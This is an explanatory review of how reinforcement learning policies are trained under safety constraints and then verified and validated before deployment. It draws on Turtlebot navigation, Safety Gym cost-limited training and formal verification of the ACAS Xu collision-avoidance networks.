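# Verification and Validation of Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Before Real-World Deployment

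## How a safe policy is built and how it is checked

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The software, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Most modern policies are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with many numerical settings learned in training. Nobody can tell from reading those settings whether the policy will drive a robot into a person. Developers who want to use a policy outside the laboratory therefore need other grounds for trusting it, and they have borrowed methods from software verification, control engineering and statistics.

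### The task and the safety specification

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of policies to drive a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot common in research, through an arena to a target without using a map. Seven laser sensors, 30 degrees apart, measure the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and to the sides, up to one metre away. At each step, the policy takes those seven readings and the target's distance and direction, and chooses to move forward, turn left or turn right. Its network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

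Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write as

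E [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here R is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The Turtlebot fits this description imperfectly because the true state includes things the policy never observes. Its sensors cover only the nearby surroundings, so two different places can produce the same nine inputs.

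At each step, Amir and colleagues rewarded the robot with three times the distance it had moved closer to the target, minus 0.001 for the time spent. The robot received a final +1 for reaching the target and a final −1 for hitting an obstacle. This makes a collision one penalty among several, whereas a safety specification treats it separately by stating precisely what must never happen, or may happen only with a stated probability.

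The robot's specification might be "always not collide". *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as □(¬COLLIDE) in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. This is a closed-loop property because it covers everything that happens as the robot and the arena act on each other over time. A single-decision property is narrower and concerns one output of the network. For example, when the sensors register an obstacle straight ahead and another direction is free, the network must not select "forward". Both kinds of property come with conditions. Many specifications pair an assumption with a guarantee, according to the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026). For example, the guarantee might be that the robot avoids collisions, on the assumption that the obstacles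 stand still and the sensor error stays below a centimetre. A property's operating region is the set of starting states and conditions for which developers claim that it holds.

A robot that spins on the spot forever satisfies both collision requirements. Amir and colleagues found policies that alternated endlessly between a right turn and a left turn. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes safety properties, which rule out a bad event, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happen, and a useful robot needs both. One recorded crash is enough to refute a safety property, but no finite recording of a spinning robot can refute a liveness property, because the robot might have stopped spinning later.

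### Why a high score is weak evidence of safety

Suppose a Turtlebot policy collides in one run out of a thousand. If we count only the final rewards and ignore discounting, each collision turns a +1 into a −1, so the average score falls by 0.002. Two extra steps on every run lower it by the same amount. A training algorithm that maximises the average therefore does not favour a slightly slower policy that never crashes over a slightly faster one that occasionally does. With a heavier penalty, each crash lowers the score more, but greater speed can still offset the loss.

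Corsi and colleagues showed that a policy can score well in testing and still be unsafe. They used PPO, a standard training algorithm, to train more than 250 agents on Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task. The agents differed only in their random starting parameters. The five best reached the target in 91 to 97 percent of runs, and none collided in 100 random trials each. A verification tool, which searches mathematically for inputs that lead to an unsafe action, found such inputs for all five. These inputs might be too unusual to occur in practice, but the same policies did collide in further runs, at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 percent. A hundred trials are too few to reliably expose faults this rare, since a policy that crashes once in 300 runs has about a 72 percent chance of completing them without a collision.

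The policy's actions also affect which situations it meets next, unlike an image classifier's labels. A robot that turns slightly late may end up somewhere it rarely visited in training, where it is more likely to err again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this problem in imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. The expert rarely strays, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. One standard remedy is to run the learned policy, ask the expert for the correct action in each state the policy reaches, and retrain on the answers.

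Such errors can grow exponentially. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control tasks in which a lower bound on the error grows by a factor of 17/16 with each additional step, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of more than 400. The tasks are deliberately difficult, and the result concerns imitation learning. Reinforcement learning suffers less from this problem during training, because the agent practises in the states that its own actions lead to. This protection weakens when the real surroundings differ from the training ones. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that even a policy that withstands small disturbances at every step can accumulate enough error over a long run to cause an accident.

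### Training, checking and enforcement

Developers can work on safety while they design and train the policy, between training and deployment, and during operation. During training they can set a limit on accidents alongside the reward, restrict which actions the agent tries while it explores, or vary friction, mass and other physical properties in the simulator so that the policy learns to handle different conditions. These measures shape what the policy does, and a checking tool can confirm little safe behaviour if the policy is bad to begin with. But Corsi and colleagues class constrained training and safe exploration as heuristics because neither guarantees correct behaviour on every input. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) say the problem is that developers typically train a policy without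 defining its operating region, so a good training result does not show where the policy is fit to use.

A policy designed to be safe also needs checking because the result of training depends partly on luck. Amir and colleagues kept 780 Turtlebot policies that all had a success rate of at least 96 percent in training, which gave no reason to favour one over another. Verification exposed differences among them, including collisions, endless loops and needlessly cautious driving. Corsi and colleagues analysed hundreds of near-perfect policies and found none that was safe over the entire range of inputs. The training recipe was the same each time, so approving the recipe would not have been enough, and the particular network to be deployed has to be examined.

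Pre-deployment verification checks whether a finished policy, taken as fixed, meets its specification. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues classify the methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they examine a single decision or many steps, and how strong a guarantee they give. A robot's owner worries about a collision anywhere along the route, which depends on behaviour over many steps, but the most mature tools examine single decisions. Only three entries in the survey's comparison table handle many-step behaviour, and the field lacks standard benchmarks for it.

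The reason for the imbalance is largely computational. A tool needs only the network to check a single decision, but to check a run of ten it needs ten linked copies of the network and a model of how the arena responds to each action, because each output affects the next input. Even one copy is hard to check because exact verification of common neural networks is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Checking also gives the developer a verdict without fixing the policy. A newer group of methods maps all the inputs on which a policy fails, so that developers can retrain it on them. The survey reports that on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs, while a sampling method covered 90.5 percent of them in 0.3 seconds, with an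 error of 0.06 percent.

In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to ever verify every part of an autonomous system, and saw more promise in monitoring the system while it runs. When a monitor detects trouble, it can hand control to a fallback controller, which is a simpler, trusted program. This works only if the monitor detects the trouble early enough for the fallback to recover. Alternatively, a shield can block or replace individual unsafe actions.

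The shield acts at run time, but most of the work is done beforehand. In the procedure of Pranger and Könighofer, engineers first write a simplified MDP that keeps only the features relevant to safety. For each state and action, a program then calculates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. During operation, the shield maps the sensor readings to a state of the model, looks up the stored risk of the proposed action, and substitutes another action if the risk exceeds the chosen limit. The guarantee is a mathematical result about the model, so it applies to the robot only if the model describes the surroundings correctly and the shield identifies the right state. Shields can also be slow. When Corsi and colleagues had one check every decision in Particle World, it added a 31- to 40-fold overhead, although it changed at most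 11 percent of the actions.

### Verification and validation

Engineers divide the checking into two tasks, verification and validation. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* defines verification as proof that a product complies with its written requirements, and validation as a demonstration that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. For a learned policy, verification means checking it against the specification, by proof or by statistical evidence, while validation means checking that the specification, the model and the policy suit the real task.

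The Turtlebot could pass verification and fail validation. At the sensors' full range of one metre, neighbouring laser beams are about half a metre apart, so a table leg can fit between them. A developer could prove that the policy never drives forward when a beam detects an obstacle ahead, and the robot could still hit the table. The proof would be correct, but the developer would have written a requirement about sensor readings when they wanted one about tables.

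In the handbook, NASA discusses systems that pass verification and then fail validation, and recommends working out early with users how they intend to operate the system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a milder case involving a robotic arm for catching debris in orbit. Its developers wrote 20 formal requirements and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical rig. The hardware's limitations exposed gaps in some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

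Research papers often use "verification" and "validation" loosely. Corso and colleagues note that many of the algorithms in their survey serve both purposes, and say they chose "validation" to emphasise testing full prototypes in simulation. Official standards do not make the distinction clear either. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* quotes IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, which defines software validation as confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification. Many engineers would call that verification. The chapter also criticises the standard definitions for having no word for software that meets its specification but behaves badly in a situation the specification overlooked. A reader who sees "validated" in a paper should therefore check what the researchers compared, and against what.

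### What each kind of evidence supports

A proof covers every case in a stated set, including the infinitely many that nobody could test. To obtain one, a verification tool looks for a counterexample, which is an input or starting situation in which the policy breaks the specification. Amir and colleagues give the example of a toy network with two inputs and one output, where the output must always stay below 7. The inputs 0 and 2 produce 22, so the requirement fails. If the tool had established that no pair of inputs breaks the requirement, it would have proved that the requirement holds for all inputs.

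Many tools avoid the exhaustive search by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network could produce and perhaps some it could not. Suppose the sensors measure the distance to an obstacle ahead to within a centimetre, and that over all the readings in that range the network's score for "forward" lies between 0.1 and 0.4 while its score for "left" lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Then "forward" can never score highest, and the decision is safe. If the two ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of outputs that never occur. The tool can then split the readings into smaller groups and try again.

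A verification method is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never passes an unsafe system as safe. It is complete if it always ends in either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Over-approximation without the splitting is sound but incomplete, so it can fail to settle whether a system is safe. This is less serious than unsoundness, which can lead a method to approve an unsafe system. A method can be sound and complete even if its assumptions are false.

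When developers cannot prove that a policy is safe, they can estimate an upper bound on the probability of a violation. They draw many scenarios at random, simulate the policy in each and count the violations. Curcio and colleagues state that if a test finds none, the probability of a violation is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − δ. The confidence describes the test procedure, which would pass a policy with a violation probability above ε at most a fraction δ of the time. If the number N of independent runs is fixed beforehand, the bound follows from (1 − ε)ᴺ = δ. At 95 percent confidence, 100 runs without a violation give a bound of about 3 percent, and a bound of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000. The bound applies to scenarios drawn in the same way as the test scenarios. It does not transfer to a building with different furniture, or across the sim-to-real gap (the difference between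 a policy's behaviour in simulation and in the world).

A single genuine counterexample shows that the policy does not meet the specification. Falsification, the deliberate search for counterexamples, can therefore show that a policy is unsafe, but a search that finds none may have missed some. A counterexample also does not show how often the failure will happen. When a check covers a single decision, the counterexample may be a combination of sensor readings that no arrangement of obstacles in a real room could produce, so developers need to check whether the robot could ever encounter it.

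A successful trial shows only that the policy worked on that occasion, under those conditions. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark about software: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Trials on the real machine are still hard to replace, because they include friction, sensor faults and obstacles such as table legs that a model may have left out. They can also confirm verification results. Amir and colleagues took policies that verification had marked as flawed and ran them on a physical Turtlebot, and the robot showed the unwanted behaviour.

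## Training robots under a cost limit in Safety Gym

If a collision is one of several penalties in the reward, as it was for the Turtlebot, the developer has to choose the size of that penalty. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that developers cannot work out the right size from a safety requirement before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. They proposed recording unsafe events in a second signal, called the cost, instead of in the reward. The developer sets a limit on the cost, and the training algorithm has to find a policy that stays within it.

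OpenAI built *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of simulated robot tasks, to compare algorithms of this kind. It became a common benchmark for safe reinforcement learning.

### Robots, hazards and costs

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat floor with one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. In the Goal task, the robot moves to a marked spot, and a new spot appears each time it arrives. In Button, it must touch whichever button the simulator highlights, and in Push, it must move a box to a target. The robot earns reward for progress and for finishing.

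Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should stay out of. The robot should also avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins and, in the Button task, the wrong buttons. By default, a time step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, whether clipping the edge of a hazard or running into a gremlin, and 0 otherwise. An episode's total cost is therefore the number of its 1,000 steps on which something unsafe happened.

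Each combination of robot and task has one level with some unsafe elements and one with many, which makes 18 environments. Nine more environments have no unsafe elements and are for debugging. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route.

### Enforcing a limit on average cost

An MDP with costs and limits added to it is a constrained MDP. In the version that Ray and colleagues used, the training algorithm has to

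maximise E [ Σₜ rₜ ] subject to E [ Σₜ cₜ ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is a limit that a person chooses. They set d = 25 throughout. A robot that complies may therefore spend 2.5 percent of its time, on average, doing something unsafe.

The most common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which goes back to a standard technique for constrained optimisation. Write J_r for a policy's expected reward and J_c for its expected cost. The method replaces the constrained problem with a single score,

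L = J_r − λ (J_c − d)

in which the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training then repeats a short cycle. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm averages their costs. It adjusts the policy's network to raise the score at the present λ, and then it adjusts λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

where η is a small step size. Suppose η is 0.01 and λ stands at 0.5. If the batch has an average cost of 65, the excess is 40 and λ rises to 0.9, so unsafe steps become more expensive in the next round. If the average then drops to 15, λ falls to 0.8. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. The developer no longer has to guess this price, and only has to choose d.

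As a side effect, this rule tends to push a policy's average cost up to the limit during training. Whenever the average is below the limit, the penalty on cost falls, and the policy takes more risk if risk brings reward. A cost of 24 under a limit of 25 therefore means that the method is working as intended.

The penalty weight λ also reacts late, because it rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe the resulting oscillation, in which λ drops once the policy is back under the limit, the reward dominates the score again, and the next updates can push the policy over it again. One remedy is PID control, an engineering method that makes λ respond to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing, as well as its accumulated total. On *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see through a camera, the plain Lagrangian version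 of PPO stayed close to the limits but fluctuated across them, and often earned the lowest reward. The PID version met the limits consistently. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances.

### Constrained policy optimization and its bound

Achiam and three colleagues published a different method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), in 2017. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within d. Two policies are close if their average KL divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most a small number δ. When no nearby policy meets the cost limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost most. It does not carry a penalty weight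 on cost over from one round to the next.

The predictions rely on states that the old policy visited, whereas the new policy will visit slightly different ones. Keeping the policies close limits the error. For discounted costs, Achiam and his colleagues proved that the new policy satisfies

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest difference in expected future cost, over all states, between taking one action from the new policy and taking one from the old policy, if the old policy takes over afterwards. The proof assumes that some nearby policy meets the predicted limit, that the algorithm solves each update exactly, and that it knows the true cost differences. A neural network trained on samples doesn't satisfy any of these assumptions exactly. CPO also uses a linear approximation of the cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang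 and colleagues, 2023) notes that these approximations occasionally produce inappropriate updates.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times ε. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.07. The bound gives developers a reason to keep updates small, but they cannot use it to certify a robot.

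### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments, with three runs each. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, received no information about costs. TRPO is an older, related algorithm that explicitly limits the size of each policy update. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO, which scores 1 in both columns. The right-hand column counts only cost above the limit, so 0 means full compliance.

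| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods brought cost close to the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but removed less than half of the excess cost, even though it was the method with a bound on constraint violation. Ray and colleagues attributed the remaining excess to approximation errors in CPO and noted that the result contradicted the 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues.

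Averages over 18 environments do not show how the Lagrangian methods complied with the cost limit. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a relative reward of 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05, so the robot stayed fairly safe by achieving almost nothing. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.57. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that the scores did not show the best each algorithm could do.

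### Results on the successor benchmark

Ji and colleagues, mostly at Peking University, rebuilt the benchmark in 2023 as Safety-Gymnasium. They replaced the abandoned software that connected it to the physics simulator and adjusted the Point and Car robots, which tended to shake. They also added new robots, camera-based and multi-robot tasks, and "velocity" tasks that reward a legged robot for running but assign a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Scores on the old and new versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

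By 2026 the better algorithms no longer had to give up most of the reward on the easier tasks. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve methods on nine tasks, with a cost limit of d = 25 and five runs each. The paper's own method adds a correction to the Lagrangian penalty while the policy is over the limit, and weakens that correction where a small change to the network has a large effect on cost. On the Goal task with Point, it earned a reward of 23.8 at an average cost of 23.7. PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, and CPO earned 22.6 but went slightly over the limit, at 26.9. On the harder Button task with Car, the best reward within the limit was 0.7, compared with 27.1 on the Goal task with the same robot.

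Liu and colleagues kept costs further below the limit. Their method works on algorithms that learn from stored experience. Where a learned estimate predicts a high cost, the method samples nearby actions, picks one with a lower predicted cost and pulls the policy towards it. The weight on this pull stays the same when the policy returns below the limit, which is meant to stop the oscillation. On PointGoal1, the less crowded Goal task with Point, the version based on the SAC algorithm earned a reward of 25.6 at an average cost of 12.6 over 500 test episodes. SAC with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty earned 20.6 at an average cost of 21.3.

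But the standard deviation of the new method's cost was 16.7, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit of 25. If all had stayed within it, the standard deviation could have been at most about 12.5, given the mean of 12.6.

The numbers also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran SAC with a Lagrangian penalty on PointGoal1 too, but measured an average cost of 48, more than double Liu and colleagues' figure and nearly twice the limit. They trained for one million steps, compared with Liu and colleagues' three million, which may explain part of the gap.

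### When the average hides the worst episodes

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 percent of episodes and 250 in the other 10 percent. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 250 = 25, so it exactly meets a limit of d = 25. Yet in one episode out of ten, the robot spends a quarter of its time doing something unsafe. Because J_c − d is zero, the Lagrangian rule leaves λ unchanged, just as it would for a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode.

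Such a policy's average cost is also hard to measure, because its episode costs have a standard deviation of 75. Ray and colleagues trained the Point robot in batches of 30 episodes, and an average over 30 such episodes would typically miss the true value by about 14. Someone who tested the finished policy in 20 episodes would have a 12 percent chance of seeing no cost.

The usual solution is to limit the worst outcomes instead. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) writes this constraint as CVaR ≤ β, where β is the limit. For α = 0.1, a tester can run 100 episodes and average the ten highest costs. The policy in the example has a CVaR of 250, ten times the limit, so it fails.

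Tetteh and Fleming measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. It ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, so no policy passed. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on their average cost across all episodes. CPO on PointGoal1 stayed within it, with a mean of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. In a further experiment, a policy on the Push task had a mean of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204, so nearly all of its cost came from one episode in ten.

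Tetteh and Fleming then tried to reduce the tail cost on two of the navigation tasks, using four kinds of stricter constraint over 38 training runs, including penalties based on CVaR itself. As the constraints tightened, the reward fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed far above the limit. On tasks with speed limits, by contrast, a method with a tail penalty kept the cost of the worst tenth of episodes within 25 in every run on three of four tasks, and in four of five runs on the last, and the robots could still run. A variant that penalised only average cost also passed on both of the tasks where they tried it, so the tail penalty does not explain the success there. They think the results differ because a legged robot can often run fast and stay under the speed limit in the same episode, whereas episodes that are both safe and successful are rare on a crowded floor. They acknowledge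 that their data cannot separate this from other differences between the two families of task.

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) reported a more encouraging result earlier. A version of PPO with a CVaR constraint performed better than PPO-Lagrangian in two environments and had lower costs. The experiment set α = 0.5, so the constraint applied to the worse half of episodes, which is a much milder demand than controlling the worst tenth. It also estimated the tail from the standard deviation, assuming that costs were normally distributed.

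CVaR is still an average over the worst episodes, so it can hide a rare, very bad episode among them. A policy that has a cost of 250 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the rest has a CVaR of exactly 25 at α = 0.1, which meets the limit. A smaller α would catch it, but testers would need many more episodes to estimate the tail, and the algorithm would have fewer bad episodes to learn from.

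Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a cost limit above zero makes sense for battery charge or wear, but not for collisions with people, because no number of collisions is acceptable. Their method aims for zero cost, and they report the share of episodes without a violation. On the crowded version of the Goal task with Point, that share was 68 percent, at an average cost of 18. The policy would have met the usual limit of 25 even though almost a third of its episodes contained a violation, and the average cost in those episodes was about 56. CPO reached 86 percent with the limit set to zero, but its reward was negative.

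### The case for cost limits, and the missing certificate

Supporters of constrained training value it because the algorithm needs a cost signal at each step but, unlike a shield, no model of the robot's surroundings. It also works with the large networks and continuous controls of modern reinforcement learning. Ray and colleagues add that safety engineers already think in terms of hazards to avoid, and that a separate cost can be reused when the task changes. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

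This is a good case for using the method during training. However, the method does not make the learning itself safe, which was part of the original aim, because an agent of this kind has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation or somewhere that can contain the violations.

Training produces a network and a record of its costs on sampled layouts, but no certificate that the policy will stay within its cost limit. Tetteh and Fleming note that with neural networks the Lagrangian method does not guarantee even the limit on average cost, let alone one on the tail of the cost distribution. The cost signal may also be wrong. In Safety Gym the simulator records the position of every hazard, while the designer of a real robot has to decide what counts as unsafe and find a way to detect it. Ray and colleagues accept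 that a badly designed cost can produce an unsafe agent, and suggest that human feedback could help agents learn the cost as well as the reward.

The trained network needs its own checks. Some developers alternate training with verification or keep a shield in place while the agent learns. Wagner and colleagues, whose method aims for zero violations, recommend pairing it with safeguards during deployment.

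## Proving single decisions of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises the unmanned aircraft to keep its course or to turn. Since 2017, researchers have tested proof tools for neural networks on an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which is still a standard benchmark.

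Engineers computed the ACAS Xu policy from a mathematical model of aircraft encounters and then trained networks to reproduce it, whereas the Safety Gym robots learned their policies by trial and error. The checking problem is the same, because in both cases the developer has to check whether a network that nobody can read meets a requirement.

### From a score table to 45 small networks

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes how engineers generate the advice. They treat an encounter as an MDP, divide distances, angles and speeds into a grid of states, and compute a score Q(s, a) for every advisory a in every state s. All scores start at zero. A program then updates them repeatedly with the Bellman equation,

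Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Each update adds the immediate reward to the discounted score of the best advisory in the next state, averaged over all possible next states. This method, dynamic programming, requires the transition probabilities P in advance, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can learn from experience without them.

The table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 GB, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), a network trained to approximate the table performed as well as the table in simulated encounters. Dividing the table among several small networks also made computing the advice as fast as looking it up in the table. The prototype that researchers use as a benchmark has 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB.

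Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction, the intruder's heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course, and weak and strong turns to the left and right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

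The table has a finite number of entries, but a network produces an answer for every combination of inputs, including those between the grid points. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex*, earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, and no number of simulations can rule out a wrong answer for inputs they didn't test. Engineers could avoid the problem by compressing the table another way, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes using decision diagrams, which store logical functions compactly.

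### A requirement written as constraints

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. One of them concerns an intruder directly ahead, in which case the network must never advise "clear of conflict". Written as constraints, such a property has an input part and an output part:

if ρ₁ ≤ ρ ≤ ρ₂ and −θ₀ ≤ θ ≤ θ₀, with similar ranges for the other three inputs,

then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_strong left, y_weak right, y_strong right)

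ρ is the distance to the intruder, and θ is its direction relative to the aircraft's nose. Engineers choose ρ₁, ρ₂ and θ₀ to set the region where the claim applies. Each y is the network's score for one advisory. The advisory with the lowest score is selected, so the second line means that at least one of the turns scores lower than "clear of conflict".

To look for a counterexample, a verification tool keeps the input constraints, reverses the output constraint, and searches the region for an input that makes y_clear less than or equal to all four other scores. This property is single-decision because it concerns one piece of advice.

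### Constraint solving with Reluplex and Marabou

Each layer of these networks computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive, where it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, where it outputs 0. Weighted sums are linear, so once the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the whole problem is linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, is good at finding values that satisfy a large set of linear constraints. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which could be active or inactive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

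Reluplex, a tool by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs directly. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), its key idea is to delay splitting the problem into active and inactive cases for as long as possible. Reluplex represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables. During the search, it lets these variables temporarily violate the ReLU function and repairs the violations one at a time.

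Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose that the tool has to find an input x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1. It proceeds as follows:

1. It sets every variable to 0. The output y is too small, so it raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so it raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.5.
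3. That ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible, so it raises the input to 0.5.
4. The input of the first ReLU is x itself, so x must also be 0.5. The second ReLU then receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as it should.

All constraints now hold, and the tool has found its answer, x = 0.5, without splitting any ReLU into cases.

On harder problems, the repairs can repeat without making progress. When Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two, assuming that the ReLU is active in one half and inactive in the other. It also keeps calculating tighter limits on the variables. If the limits allow a ReLU to be only active or only inactive, no split is necessary. If they contradict each other, the tool abandons that branch. The property holds if every branch ends in a contradiction. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about a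 tenth of the ReLUs, the limits made splits on the others unnecessary.

In a test of eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question, Reluplex answered all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

The ten properties were harder to check. Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks, because some properties apply to many networks and others to only one. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The completed checks took about ten days of computing time. The property about an intruder directly ahead held on all 42 networks they checked it on.

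Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that these violations were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, they may continue to recommend it even when the intruder is far away. Verification worked correctly and exposed a validation problem, because the written property did not match what the engineers wanted.

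Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Marzari and colleagues list it as sound and complete, and it also handles convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. In their work on Marabou, Katz and colleagues checked the first four properties on all 45 networks. Those 180 checks, plus six for properties that each apply to one network, make up the ACAS Xu benchmark that researchers now use.

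### Bound propagation with splitting

Another approach starts from the whole input region and calculates which outputs are possible. In the simplest version, a tool gives each input a lower and an upper limit and passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. A ReLU replaces any negative limit with 0. The result is an over-approximation of the possible outputs.

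The tool then compares this set with the unsafe set, which contains all outputs that break the property. There are three possible results:

- The sets do not touch. The decision is safe for every input in the region.
- The over-approximation lies entirely inside the unsafe set. Every input in the region breaks the property.
- The sets partly overlap. The check is inconclusive.

For example, take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and the output

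y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The property to prove is y < 1.5. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the interval for y is [0, 2]. This interval overlaps the unsafe set, so the check is inconclusive. The interval is too wide because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they can never both be active.

The tool can split the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₁ − x₂ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ − x₁ lies in [−1, 0], so the second ReLU outputs 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. In the other case, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover all inputs, so y never exceeds 1, which proves that it stays below 1.5.

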